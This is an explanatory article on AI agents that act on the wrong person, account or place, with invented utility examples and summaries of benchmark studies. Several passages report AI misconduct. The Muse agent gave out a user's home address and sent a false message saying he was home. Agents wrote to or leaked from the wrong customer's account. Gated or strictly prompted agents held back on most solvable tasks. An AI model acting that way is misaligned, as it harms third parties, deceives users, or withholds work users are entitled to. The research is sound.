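# Harms from AI agents acting on misidentified people and places

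## How an AI agent comes to act on the wrong person or place

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as those for sending a message, booking a visit or changing a customer's record. The target of an action is the particular person, record, organisation or place it affects. A wrong-target action is the right kind of action carried out on the wrong target, such as emailing the wrong Alex or closing the account of a customer who has the same name as the one who asked. People made these mistakes long before agents existed, but when an agent does the task, there may be nobody who checks the name against the address before it acts.

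In an invented example, a collections clerk at a utility tells an AI agent with access to the billing system to cut off the supply of J. Alvarez on Elm Street for non-payment. The name and street match both Jorge Alvarez at number 41, who owes seven months of bills, and Julia Alvarez at number 14, who has paid all of hers. The clerk means Jorge and has never heard of Julia. Utility shutoffs are common. Energy Equity Project's *From Fame to Shame….And Back Again?* (2026), a post by an advocacy group, puts the number in the US in 2024 at 10.3 million. If one in ten thousand of those had hit the wrong household, about a thousand homes would have been cut off by mistake.

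### From the request to the cut-off

The clerk's request for "J. Alvarez on Elm Street" rests on the unstated assumption that exactly one customer fits that description. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of agent errors on presuppositions. A listener normally accepts a presupposition unless there is evidence against it, and for an agent that evidence can come from a tool result.

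A shared name is only the most obvious way for the assumption to fail. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) lists several others, most of which could also happen at the utility. Jorge may have one account for his house and another for a workshop down the road. A closed account from an old tenancy may sit beside the live one. The billing and metering systems may each contain a different Alvarez. Sometimes neither the request nor the records show which person or account is meant, and only the clerk can settle it.

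The agent now runs a lookup, a tool call that searches for a record or place and returns one or more results. Jorge and Julia are both candidates, since either could be the person meant. Whether the agent sees both depends on how the search tool was written. The tool may list both, return one with a field giving the number of matches as two, or return only the record that comes first in storage. In the last case, the agent sees a single J. Alvarez no matter how many the utility has. Zhao and colleagues used a Gemini model to review the source code of 418 lookup tools. Among the non-benchmark tools that cap their results, about two in five don't indicate that more records exist. Nearly all of those cap at ten or more, so they would still show both Alvarezes. But with a more common surname, a tool that caps at ten would leave out the right customer if that record came eleventh.

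A lookup can only return what the database holds, and somebody has usually done some matching in there already. Record linkage, also called entity resolution, means deciding whether two records describe the same person or thing. A utility does it when it buys a competitor and merges the customer files, or when it clears out duplicates. It can go wrong in two directions:

- A false match treats two records as one person or thing when they describe two. The clean-up program sees the same initial, surname and street, merges the accounts, and Jorge's debt lands on Julia.
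- A missed match treats two records as different when they describe the same person or thing. Jorge has a second record under "Alvares", which holds his overdue bills, and nobody has joined it to the first.

The missed match is the harder of the two to notice here. If the misspelt record is the only one that lists Elm Street, a search for "Alvarez" on that street finds only Julia, who is the wrong woman, even though the search tool works perfectly. A second identifier, such as a birth date or a house number, would expose the problem if somebody asked for one.

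Records also go out of date when nobody updates them. Chaudhary (2026), in *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale*, built a file of households from North Carolina's 2016 voter register, covering 3.6 million people, and compared it with the register eight years later. The file still contained the current address of 83.1% of those who were still registered, but only 32.2% of the households it returned for them were exactly right. The test is strict, since a single departure or arrival makes a household wrong, and results from a voter roll may not apply to a billing file. But both figures come from the same searches, so anyone who judged the file by the first alone would have thought it fairly reliable.

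For the utility, the stale fact is more likely to be who lives at number 41. Suppose Jorge closed his account and moved out in August, and the new tenant's application is still waiting in a queue. Cutting off the electricity for Jorge's debt then leaves the new tenant without power, possibly without notice. *Residential utility customers* (Chilsen, 2026), a guide from the Citizens Utility Board in Illinois, lists the lack of a customer of record at an address as one of the most common grounds for disconnection without warning. The agent's memory can also be out of date. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 synthetic cases, tests whether outdated details about a user still influence what an agent does.

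Now suppose that the records are in order and both candidates come back. The agent has to choose. Suresh Babu and Indukuri describe the choice as a score $s(m, e, S)$ between 0 and 1, which expresses how well candidate $e$ fits the words $m$, given the state $S$ of the systems the agent works in. The simplest rule takes the highest:

$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_{e} \; s(m, e, S)$$

This rule always picks the highest-scoring person, even when the scores are nearly tied. If Julia scores 0.51 and Jorge 0.49, perhaps because the agent dealt with her account last week, the rule picks Julia just as it would if she had scored 0.99.

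An agent that chooses the right customer can still act on the wrong account, because it has to write an account number into the call to the disconnection tool. Suppose Jorge's number is 4471-208 and Julia's is 4471-280. In *When AI Acts on the Wrong Identity*, Hogkinson, a security researcher at Cisco, warns specifically about this step. Language models produce likely strings, while a database lookup requires the exact one, and a model may swap one valid identifier for another when it writes the call. Hogkinson gives no figures on how often that happens. This error should be distinguished from a wrong choice because a review of the agent's reasoning would miss it if the agent correctly settled on Jorge and then entered Julia's number.

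Geocoding turns an address into map coordinates, and reverse geocoding turns coordinates into an address. A utility might use geocoding to send a van to a house and reverse geocoding to work out which house a meter belongs to. If a geocoder estimates the position of number 41 from where 41 falls in the street's range of numbers, it can place the pin on the neighbour's house. Reverse geocoding that pin then gives the neighbour's complete address, with no sign that the position was estimated. If the next town also has an Elm Street, the van may go to the wrong town.

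Errors in the link between an account and a building can last for years. Plasencia (2026), in *Duke Energy refunds Largo woman after nearly 5 years of wrong bills*, reported that Duke Energy had mistakenly linked a Florida homeowner's billing account to a luxury home in another town, and that she paid extremely high power bills for nearly five years. An agent that relied on such a link to disconnect power could pick the right customer and copy the right number but still cut power to the wrong house.

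Then the tool runs and Julia's power goes off. The utility can restore it within minutes of finding out, but that won't undo the harm if medicine has spoiled in her fridge or she has spent a night without a breathing machine. An action is irreversible if nobody can fully undo its harm once it has taken effect, even if the service can be restored. Turning the power back on also doesn't correct the records of the disconnection. The billing system marks Julia as cut off for non-payment, an overnight export may send that to a debt collector, and the agent's summary of the job goes into her account notes, where the next agent will read it.

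### Why nothing appears to fail

Suresh Babu and Indukuri separate two things that tests of agents often run together. Write $t(a)$ for the tool that an action $a$ uses and $\hat{e}(a)$ for its target, with $t^*$ and $e^*$ for the ones the user intended. A wrong-target action is then any action for which

$$t(a) = t^* \;\wedge\; \hat{e}(a) \neq e^*$$

A test that checks only whether the agent chose the right tool, or whether the arguments have the right format, would miss the mistaken disconnection of Julia Alvarez. She is a customer, her account number exists, and the clerk did want the agent to use the tool that cuts off a customer's supply. In trials, agents that had to act without asking never chose the wrong tool, but they acted on the wrong target in about a quarter of runs.

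An invented account number would have been far less dangerous, because the billing system would have rejected it and the agent or the clerk would have seen an error message. Hogkinson gives an example in which the wrong identifier is a real one. An automated response to malware isolates a healthy computer because the model substituted that computer's identifier for the infected one's. The infected computer stays on the network, and the logs record the response as a success.

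Agents depend heavily on such error messages. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six language models multi-step tasks and altered one tool result in each of the faulty runs. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so in 58.8%. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which Kraishan had changed nothing. One of the silent alterations was to drop an item from a list, which is much like a lookup leaving out the second Alvarez. The six models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the percentages may not hold for current agents.

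A wrong value is no easier to catch when the agent itself sends it. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), researchers put one valid but wrong argument into an agent's first tool call. Among the runs in which every call passed validation, 186 of the 277 tasks that had come out right without this change came out wrong with it. It was rare for an agent to notice the odd result and repeat the call correctly.

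The people involved are unlikely to catch the mistake either. The clerk gets a message that the job is done, and Jorge, whose lights are still on, has little reason to complain. Julia has the best reason to object, but she is not in the conversation. Only she knows that something is wrong, and she doesn't know that an agent exists or what it was told to do.

Advance warning helps Julia only if the agent makes the mistake early enough. Chilsen explains that a utility in Illinois normally has to send a written notice, in red and in its own envelope, and to phone 48 hours ahead if it has a current number. If the agent had picked Julia before the notices went out, she would have received one and could have called to dispute it. But if the agent handles only the last step, the notice and the phone call correctly go to Jorge, and Julia gets no warning.

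### What does not count: the Muse case

In September 2026 an agent sent a stranger to a man's home at night, which sounds like the same kind of error. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes the case. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed on a price with a buyer, gave him Robb's home address and arranged the pickup. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was not there and did not know that any of this had happened.

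Early coverage left open whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Sood (2026) wrote *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* while Meta was still investigating. Robb later learned that he had granted an "always allow" permission when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had still expected the agent to check with him before it accepted an offer or told anyone where he lived.

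In this episode, Muse identified the right buyer, the right seller and the right address. The house number matched, so asking for a second identifier would have changed nothing. The failures were of consent, since Robb did not understand what he had agreed to, and of truthfulness, since the message placed him at home when he was out. If Muse had sent the buyer to another Matt Robb in Toronto, that would have been a wrong-target action, and different checks might have stopped it.

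### Where the check could go

A house number in the clerk's request would have distinguished Jorge from Julia, but it would not have prevented an error caused by an outdated record or a misplaced map pin. There are four views on how to check the target. The first is that the lookup tool should do it, either by listing every matching customer or by returning none until the clerk supplies a detail that matches only one. The second is that the agent should do it, by refusing to act until the evidence points to a single target. The third is that a person should see the name, address and action together and confirm them before anything happens. The fourth is that a check is worthwhile only where the likely harm from a wrong target outweighs the drawbacks of the delay.

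## The view that lookups should show or check every possible match

When the clerk's agent searches for J. Alvarez on Elm Street, the search tool finds both Jorge and Julia in the customer table. If it returns only one of them, the result misleads the agent, any program that reviews the agent's plan and the clerk who reads the summary. On this view, the tool should return both customers, or return neither until the clerk supplies a detail that fits only one. Zhao and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They set out a rule for when an agent may act, prove a limit on what any agent can do with a poor search tool, and test agents with several kinds of search.

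### When an agent may act

A request relies on claims that the user takes for granted or states outright. Under the rule, an agent may act only if each of those claims reaches one of three states before the user loses the chance to object:

- The agent has seen that the claim holds. For instance, a search that lists every match returned one J. Alvarez.
- The agent asked, and the user answered. The clerk said which Alvarez, or explicitly told the agent to go ahead anyway.
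- The agent told the user about the doubt while the action could still be undone.

In symbols, let $\Pi(u)$ be the set of claims behind the request $u$. An agent may carry out action $a$ if and only if

$$\Pi(u) \subseteq H_a \cup R_a \cup D_a$$

Here $H_a$ contains the claims that are true in every state of the records consistent with what the agent has observed. $R_a$ contains the claims that the agent put to the user as open questions and that the user then settled in favour of the action or waived. $D_a$ contains the claims that the agent disclosed in time.

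The rule ignores how likely a second match is, unlike policies that weigh the benefit of asking a question against the burden. Under this rule, how often the agent must ask depends on the search tool. If the tool returns only the first match, the agent can't tell whether another customer also fits, so it has to ask every time, even when there is only one match. If the tool lists or counts all matches, the agent can go ahead when there is one and ask when there are more. The clerk then has fewer questions to answer and fewer mistakes to deal with.

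Telling the user about other matches can't justify an irreversible action, and agents often fail to do it even where it could help. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 agents a reversible action and a tool for reversing it. Several agents that had previously held back acted more often. But of the 12 agents that acted when the search had counted a second match, 11 told the user about that match in at most half of those runs.

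### Why a careful agent can't make up for a silent tool

Suppose Julia is also behind on her bills, so nothing in her account looks odd. She could be the only J. Alvarez on Elm Street, or Jorge could live there too, with the tool returning only Julia because her record is stored first. The agent gets the same instruction and the same search result in both cases, so it has no basis for behaving differently.

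Zhao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $\alpha_w(\pi)$ be the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ acts in world $w$ before it asks the user anything. The policy includes the model, its prompt and any checks on it. If every read that the agent may perform gives results with the same distribution in worlds $w$ and $w'$, then

$$\alpha_w(\pi) = \alpha_{w'}(\pi)$$

The proof goes step by step. The agent's first move depends only on its instructions, which are the same in both worlds. The result of that move has the same distribution in both, so the second move does too, and this continues until the agent acts or asks. If the worlds are only similar, the two probabilities can differ by at most the total variation distance between the transcripts, which is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any set of transcripts.

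A second result covers extra checks, such as a warning in the prompt, a gate in front of the action or a second model that reviews the plan. If a check lowers the rate of unasked cut-offs by 60 points when there are two customers, it lowers the rate by the same amount when there is only one. The check can make the agent more cautious, but it can't help the agent tell these two cases apart. The same would be true of the gates inside the agent that Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested, if the search gave them only the first match.

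There are two ways around the theorem. It covers only what happens before the first question, so it doesn't apply to an agent that always asks. Real records also have details that may show the agent it has the wrong person. In the original example, Julia has paid all her bills, so an agent that looked at her balance might wonder why the clerk wants to cut her off.

### What agents did about a second match

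To test how much the search result matters, Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 task templates. Each was a request for one action on one record, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The agent had a search tool, a tool for opening a record by its number, and a tool for taking the action, which was described as permanent. Its prompt gave only its role. Either one or two records fitted the request, and each agent ran each combination 80 times. No user was available to answer questions, so an agent broke the rule if it acted when two records fitted.

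The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent acted. The earlier agents are 36 models from many vendors (35 in the row with the note). The other three were the newest Claude and GPT models available in October 2026.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record, and only one fits | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| First of two, with no sign of the other | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
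| First of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| First of two, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
| First of two, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both records | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Showing the earlier agents a count of the matching records did much less to stop them from acting than listing the records. With a count, 23 of the 36 agents acted in more than half of their runs, compared with six when they saw both records. Most agents could say how many records matched when the researchers asked separately, yet most of those agents still acted in at least a quarter of the runs with a count.

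Whether an agent acted seems to have depended on whether it checked the second record. Earlier agents acted in 8.4% of runs when they opened that record first, and in 73.9% when they did not. The agents chose whether to open it, so some of that gap may reflect differences between careful and careless agents. The same pattern appeared within a single model. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in 8% of runs and acted in 95%. At high effort, it opened the record in 95% and acted in 3%.

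The three newest models opened the second record every time there was a count, and never acted. The second row of the table is therefore the most important for this view. When nothing indicated another record, the same models acted about as often as they did when only one existed, so their caution depends on a sign in the search result.

A note that other records may match did prompt the newest models to ask, but not usefully, because they asked nearly every time, whether one record fitted or two. With the note, they acted in 3% to 14% of runs when two records fitted and in 4% to 13% when only one did. This is to be expected from the theorem, since the note is the same in both cases.

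The researchers also tried a prompt line that told agents to stop and ask if a description fitted more than one record. When the search gave a count of matches, the line cut how often the earlier agents acted from 54% to 9%. When the search returned only the first match, without a count, no agent's rate of acting with the line differed by more than nine percentage points between one matching record and two. With the line, 16 of the 36 agents held back in general, acting in a quarter of runs or fewer even when the search listed a single record.

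Listing both records did not always prevent mistakes either. When the request named a unique record first and then the ambiguous one, 29 of the 36 earlier agents acted on the ambiguous record in at least a third of runs. When the task was to send a record's details to a third party, five of them acted on the ambiguous record in 90% or more of runs. The three newest models were not tested on these variations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was, and it acted on the ambiguous record in 4% to 21% of runs, depending on the task and its reasoning effort.

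A confident user can make agents more likely to act despite a second match. Zhao and colleagues added the sentence "There is only one" to the request while the search counted two. Among the 18 earlier agents that reliably acted on a single record, acting rose from 65% to 78%. With the added sentence, GLM-4.7 went from opening the second record in 79% of runs to 5%, and from acting in 9% to 95%. The newest models read both records in every run and never acted.

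Earlier agents were less likely to accept false claims about the record they were about to act on. In a separate set of tasks, the user might ask the agent to delete a folder and say it was empty, when the search result showed one item in it. Of the 31 agents that ran these tasks, 27 reliably acted when the claim was true. When it was false, those 27 acted in 28% of runs if the result only counted the item and 29% if it listed the item. Without the user's claim, they acted in 67% and 69% of runs. So these agents checked the claim against the search result, and a count was enough for them to do so. They may check what a user says against the record in hand but trust statements about other records. However, the two sets of tasks differ in several ways, so there may be other reasons for the difference in behavior.

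So a clerk at the utility who adds "he's the only Alvarez on that street" could prevent the check that would have saved Julia.

### Two customers with the same name

The templates are short and artificial, so Zhao and colleagues also changed an existing retail benchmark, in which an agent handles orders and returns for a simulated customer. The benchmark's lookup by name and zip code returns the first match. This caused no problems in the original benchmark because no two of its 500 customers share both a name and a zip code.

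For each of 87 tasks, the researchers added another customer with the same name and zip code but a different street, email address and set of orders. Thirteen earlier agents ran every task, with a language model playing the customer. In the runs below, the customer knew their street address and gave it if the agent asked.

The team compared four lookups. The benchmark's own lookup returns the first match. A complete lookup returns every match. A masked lookup also returns every match, with part of each house number hidden but the street name visible. The fourth is a street check, which works in steps:

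1. The agent searches by name and zip code, and the server finds two customers.
2. The server returns no customer, only an error message with the number of matches and a request for a street address.
3. The agent asks the customer for the address and searches again.
4. The server returns an account only if the address matches exactly one of them.

The researchers counted a wrong-account write whenever an agent changed the other customer's records or used their payment method. They counted a leak whenever a message to the user repeated something found only in the other customer's account, such as an order number or a full address. They separately counted messages that gave only the other customer's street. Each row shows the percentage of conversations. Unless the row gives the order, this is an average over runs with the other customer stored first and runs with them stored second. The street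 column leaves out a few tasks in which the customer's own records contain that street name.

| Lookup | Wrong-account writes | Leaks | Named the other street | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one such customer exists | – | – | – | 66.0 |
| First match, other customer stored first | 25.8 | 92.0 | 28.1 | 11.8 |
| First match, both orders | 12.9 | 46.0 | 14.2 | 38.4 |
| Every match | 4.2 | 30.1 | 11.1 | 54.9 |
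| Every match, masked | 0.9 | 7.6 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| Street check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.5 |

With the first-match lookup, the harm depended entirely on which customer's record was stored first. When the right customer came first, agents never changed or leaked anything from the wrong account. When the other customer came first, agents almost always mistook that customer's account for the caller's and read out its contents, and in about a quarter of conversations they changed something in it.

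Returning every match cut writes to the wrong account by two thirds but still left leaks in nearly a third of conversations, mostly because agents read both profiles to tell the customers apart. Masking prevented most of these leaks, but agents then asked customers which address was theirs and read out both street names. Revealing a stranger's street is a smaller leak than revealing their order history, but it could matter a lot to someone hiding from a former partner.

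Warnings did little to reduce silent wrong-account writes, meaning those made before the agent had raised any doubt about the account. In runs where the simulated customer had no instruction to give a street and the other customer was stored first, the researchers counted 211 such writes in 1,131 conversations. The count was 178 with a note that other users might match, 189 with a line in the prompt, and 216 with the limit stated in the tool's description. With the complete lookup, it fell to 19.

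The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol, ran 40 of the tasks with the other customer stored first. With the first-match lookup, they made 11 and 7 wrong-account writes, so they were not much safer than the other models. When the lookup showed every match, they made no wrong-account writes and leaked nothing, but they completed only 17 and 19 tasks. With the street check, they also did no harm and completed 35 and 29 tasks, compared with 36 and 31 when there was only one customer. For these two models, the main advantage of the street check over the full list was that they completed more tasks.

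Making the agent stricter was a poor substitute. The researchers combined the note with a policy sentence saying that a name and zip code no longer identified the customer if others might match. The two newest models then made no wrong-account writes, because they stopped making writes at all. Even with only one customer in the database, their completed tasks fell from 67 of 80 to 2.

The agent also has to ask a question whose answer tells the matching customers apart. In the runs where the customer had no instruction to give a street, the two newest models wrote to the wrong account 14 times after raising a doubt about the account. Ten of these writes followed an answer that fitted both customers, and the other four came after the user told the agent to carry on with an account that the agent had called verified.

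### What tools in use return

The retail benchmark's lookup is unusually bad. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools and found only four that clearly return just the first of several matches, and three of those were in benchmarks. The fourth is a wrapper around the Google Maps geocoder, so an agent that uses it to look up "41 Elm Street" gets one point, even if two towns have that address.

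Tools that cut off a long list without indicating it are much more common. Of the 85 such tools outside the benchmarks, 73 draw on a service that reports whether more records exist, but the wrapper discards that information. For example, a tool for listing customers of the payment company Stripe drops the has_more field that Stripe's own interface returns. Restoring it should be a small change. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has no field that marks a tool's result as partial, and Zhao and colleagues suggest adding one. They picked the tools by hand, so their survey shows that the problem exists but doesn't measure how widespread it is.

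Office automation tools also use first-match lookups. Okta's *Search Users*, a help page for a step that finds users in the customer-support system Zendesk, describes a "Single user" option that returns the first match. The page recommends this option for finding a specific user, which is when a namesake does harm. Zapier, which connects business applications, uses only the first search result in its workflows by default. Its Agents product always uses all results, according to documentation quoted in *search action only returning one item*, a thread on the company's forum.

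*Stratum* (2026), which describes a memory store for coding agents, requires that no tool silently shorten its results and that every response give the current page and the number of pages. That helps only if agents request the later pages. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined logs of coding agents that used one piece of connecting software, and found no case in which an agent asked for a second page after a response that was too long. Their finding comes from a single deployment, their own, and contrasts with the newest models' habit of opening every counted record. Perhaps a coding agent that has found a usable file has no reason to look further, whereas an agent that sees a count of two reservations has a reason to open both.

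The same researchers found that the order of results hardly mattered. When the right file appeared at the top of the list more often, the accuracy of five models changed by less than three percentage points, because the models could find the file anywhere on the first page. If that carries over to customer records, a tool should show all the candidates on the first page, and their order would matter little.

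Health-record systems have long had a check similar to the street check. IHE's *Cross Gateway Patient Discovery [ITI-55]*, a standard for finding a patient's records in another network, requires a name and birth date unless the request contains a patient identifier. If several patients still match, the responding server may send a short list, or withhold the matches and name the further details that would tell them apart. The standard also warns that a list may expose information about unrelated patients, the leak that Zhao and colleagues measured.

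A server can also check for multiple matches at the moment of the action. Google Cloud's *Method* page for conditional updates describes a call that changes a health record found by its identifier, but returns an error if more than one record matches. Google Cloud's *Method* page for deletions describes a call that instead deletes every match, up to 100 by default. An agent used to the update call could expect the same error here and delete many records by mistake.

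### What a street check leaves open

The zeros for the street check are weaker evidence than they look because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, they follow from the design. The server releases an account only after an address matches it, so a truthful customer who knows their own street cannot end up in someone else's account. The experiment tested whether agents could still finish their work, and they could. It did not test a customer who lies about the street or doesn't know it. It also did not test the complete lookup with an instruction to ask for the street, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from hiding the candidates and how much from telling the agent what to ask.

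Knowing Julia's street doesn't prove that a caller is Julia either, because her ex-husband knows where she lives, and so does anyone who has seen an envelope addressed to her. Asking for the street helps an honest caller reach the right account, but the utility would still need a password or something similar to keep a dishonest caller out.

The experiment's collisions were constructed, and how much the problem matters depends on how often they happen in practice. If one request in a thousand involved a customer with a namesake in the same zip code, a first-match lookup with agents like these thirteen would lead to about 13 wrong-account writes per 100,000 requests. At one request in 100,000, it would lead to about one per million. The experiment can't establish which rate is closer for a given company, but a company could find out by counting the duplicates in its own customer table.

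The view also relies on the database being right. In the earlier case, Jorge's record is under "Alvares", so a search for J. Alvarez on Elm Street finds only Julia. Because the tool lists her as the only match, the agent may cut her off under the rule. The street check as tested would not help, because the server prompts for an address only when it finds two matches. A stricter version could require the house number every time. The clerk would say 41, the server would find no J. Alvarez there, and the job would stop. This would add a question to every request, including the vast majority that were never in doubt, and it would still fail if Jorge has moved out of number 41 and the records haven't been updated.

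## The view that the agent should refuse to act until the target is settled

When a search lists both Jorge and Julia, somebody still has to choose between them. On this view the agent chooses, but it must not act until the evidence clearly favours one candidate, and it must ask if the evidence doesn't. Suresh Babu and Indukuri proposed enforcing this with a gate that applies after the agent chooses a tool and before the tool runs.

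### How the gate works

The gate goes through five steps:

1. It looks up which targets the tool needs. An email tool needs a recipient, and may also take a thread and an attachment. The utility's disconnection tool would need a customer account.
2. It collects candidates for each person or thing that the request mentions. This search should be broad and can draw on similar spellings, recent activity and earlier conversation, because the later steps can't consider a candidate that it missed.
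3. It scores the candidates, and records the evidence for the best one so that someone can audit the choice later.
4. It tests whether the best candidate is good enough.
5. If a required target is still unsettled, it blocks the action and puts a question to the user. The question should name the candidates and a detail that separates them, such as a house number.

The gate adds two conditions to the rule of taking the highest score. Write $e_2$ for the runner-up to the top candidate $\hat{e}$. The target counts as settled only if

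$$s(m, \hat{e}, S) > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad s(m, \hat{e}, S) - s(m, e_2, S) > \delta$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable score, and the margin $\delta$ is the smallest acceptable lead over the runner-up. Some requests mention several things, and then every one of them has to pass. If $p_i$ is the best score for the $i$-th thing and $q_i$ is the runner-up's score, the tool runs only if

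$$\min_i \, p_i > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \min_i \, (p_i - q_i) > \delta$$

The agent must also have chosen a record for every target the tool requires. If the clerk wants Jorge's final notice to go to his landlord, and the agent knows which Jorge the clerk means but not which landlord, the agent sends nothing.

### The gate at the utility

Suppose the utility sets the score threshold $\tau$ at 0.8 and the minimum lead $\delta$ at 0.2. The clerk asks the agent to cut off J. Alvarez on Elm Street, and the agent scores Julia at 0.51 and Jorge at 0.49. Julia's score is below the threshold and her lead is 0.02, so the gate blocks the cut-off. The agent asks whether the clerk means Jorge at number 41 or Julia at number 14. The clerk says 41, the scores move to 0.97 for Jorge and 0.05 for Julia, and the cut-off goes ahead. The record then includes the clerk's answer, the account number and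 the seven months of unpaid bills.

The gate needs both the threshold and the margin. A different scoring method might give Jorge and Julia 0.9 each, since both fit the clerk's words perfectly. Both would then pass the threshold, and only the margin would stop the agent from acting. If the clerk had typed the wrong street and the search had found one poor match at 0.4, there would be no runner-up, and only the threshold would stop the agent.

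A broad search can also find a record that an exact lookup misses. When Jorge's record is under "Alvares", a search for "Alvarez" finds only Julia. A search that accepts near spellings might return Julia at 0.95 and Jorge's misspelt record at 0.85. Her lead of 0.10 is below the required margin, so the agent asks. It would have cut her off if the required margin were 0.05, or if the tool had returned only Julia, whatever the margin.

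The gate could also prevent copying errors, in which the agent chooses Jorge but types Julia's account number. If the gate is ordinary code and passes the chosen account number directly to the disconnection tool, the model doesn't have to write it out.

### What the gate stopped and what it held up

Suresh Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. Five models attempted every task with each of six methods, which makes 1,800 runs, or 300 per method. The models were Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two of Amazon's Nova models.

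Four of the methods required the agent to act. Depending on the method, it worked directly from the request, saw only tools related in meaning to the request, saw only the tools needed for the next step, or received a list of candidates. The other two methods let the agent refrain from acting. One was the gate with its threshold and margin, and the other combined a gate with the next-step filter and required the agent to record evidence for its choice. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome.

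| Method | Task done on the right target | Wrong target | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 74.0 | 26.0 | 0 |
| Tools filtered by meaning | 75.0 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Tools filtered by next step | 74.3 | 25.7 | 0 |
| Candidates listed | 74.0 | 26.0 | 0 |
| Gate | 31.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Gate with filter and evidence record | 26.0 | 0 | 74.0 |

Listing the candidates made no difference. In other experiments, agents held back once they saw two matching records, but here the agents that received the list had no permission to stop.

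The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of task. The next table gives the percentage of runs with a wrong target. The agents with a list of candidates had the same rates as those working directly, and the rate was zero in every row for both gates.

| Kind of task | Direct | Filtered by meaning | Filtered by next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one plausible candidate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared name | 20 | 20 | 20 |
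| Several versions of a document | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target depends on time or date | 100 | 90 | 97.5 |
| Similar customer accounts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-duplicate records | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same name in several systems | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Nothing settles the target | 100 | 92 | 100 |

The reported percentages work out to 78 wrong targets for agents working directly, and 65 of those errors came from only 13 of the 60 tasks. In eight of the 13, the target depended on time. For example, agents that had to reschedule a launch often moved an internal meeting about the launch instead. Every model failed all eight, so the wording of the tasks may be partly to blame. In the other five, neither the request nor the records settled the target, so an agent that had to act could only be wrong. The overall error rate of 26% therefore depends heavily on how many such tasks the researchers included.

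The agent with the gate acted in 95 of its 300 runs, compared with 222 for the direct method. It held back in the other 205. Nothing settled the target in 25 of those, but in the other 180 the agent could have worked out the right answer. At least 75 of those 180 involved document versions, similar accounts or near-duplicate records, where agents without a gate made no mistakes.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that the gate never asked a needless question. But their measure counts only questions on tasks with a single plausible candidate, so it leaves out all 180 of these runs. A clerk would probably notice having to answer a question in two runs out of three.

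The low completion rate also overstates the loss, because each run ended when the agent held back. At the utility, the clerk would answer "number 41" and the job would continue. The test did not measure whether the agents asked good questions, so it can't show how many of the 205 runs would have ended well after an answer.

The design limits the comparison in two ways. The agents without a gate were not allowed to ask, so the test doesn't show that a gate does better than a plain instruction to ask when in doubt, as Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge. The scores also came from prompts that told the model to compare the candidates. A calibrated model's scores would match how often it is right, so about nine in ten of the choices it scored at 0.9 would be correct. Without calibrated scores, the zeros are evidence that these models hold back when a prompt tells them to, but they don't show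 what values of $\tau$ and $\delta$ a company should use.

### Gates made of ordinary code

A gate can also be a set of fixed rules that use no model and always give the same answer to the same input. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested such rules on two kinds of action that coding agents take, running commands and editing files.

For commands, the checks test whether the syntax is valid, whether the program exists on the computer, and whether the program's help text lists the command's options. Althoubi ran them on 9,930 commands, a fifth of them valid. The checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. When the checker gave no verdict on one ambiguous style of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors.

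The syntax and program checks alone caught half of the errors with no false alarms. That share depends on the test set, because Althoubi divided the invalid commands equally into four groups and these checks catch every command in two of them. The checks take a few milliseconds once the checker has read a program's help text, so there is little reason to leave them out.

The edits are closer to the Alvarez problem, because an edit can be correct in itself and land in the wrong place. Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files and varied how each edit identified its place in the file:

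- By line number. If the file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, 99.1% of the edits silently corrupted the file.
- By function name. In 12.7% of cases the edit hit the wrong function even though the file had not changed, because two functions had the same name.
- By quoting the text it replaces. An edit that required an exact match never landed in the wrong place silently, but only 17.6% of these edits succeeded once the file had changed.

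Quoting the text to be edited was safe partly because the editing tool refused to act when the same text appeared twice. When the tool used the first match instead, about 2% of edits went to the wrong place without warning.

Althoubi then built an editing tool that also uses a threshold and a margin, but this time a program computes the scores from text similarity. If there is no unique exact match, the best candidate must score at least 0.90 and lead the runner-up by at least 0.20. The tool made one silent error in 8,320 trials. It applied 51% of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a tool that accepted any close match. The silent error rate stayed at or below 0.05% for thresholds from 0.85 to 0.95 and margins from 0.10 to 0.30, so the low rate did not depend on exact settings.

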